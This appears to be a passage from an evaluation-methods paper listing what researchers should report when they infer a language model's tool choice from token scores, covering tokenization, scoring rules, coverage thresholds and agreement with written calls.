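*JET* (2026) specifies its scoring in a few sentences. It scores the text of each answer token by token, divides by the total over the full vocabulary, uses no temperature or filtering, and keeps the boundary between the context and the answer when tokenizing. Readers can't guess these details from common practice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether the space before an answer letter belongs to the prompt or the answer, and that Lighteval, a widely used testing program, treats it differently across datasets.

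A paper that reads a tool choice from token scores should report:

- the model, the tokenizer and the exact prompt, including any part of the call that the prompt supplies
- the tokens of every candidate name, the closing tokens and the accepted spellings
- the tools that share a first token, and the success rate of guessing under the matching rule
- whether the score uses first tokens or full names, and whether it is a sum, an average or a probability rescaled over the candidates
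- the distribution of coverage, the threshold, and the number of requests excluded for each reason
- the share of each first token's probability that leads to the named tool, for every experimental condition
- the agreement with written calls when only the complete name counts as a match, with the temperature, any filters, the token limit and the number of samples
- the results for each list order and set of names
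- the layer of each reading, and any separate test at that layer
- the first-token and full-name scores for every request, so that others can recompute the result with either score
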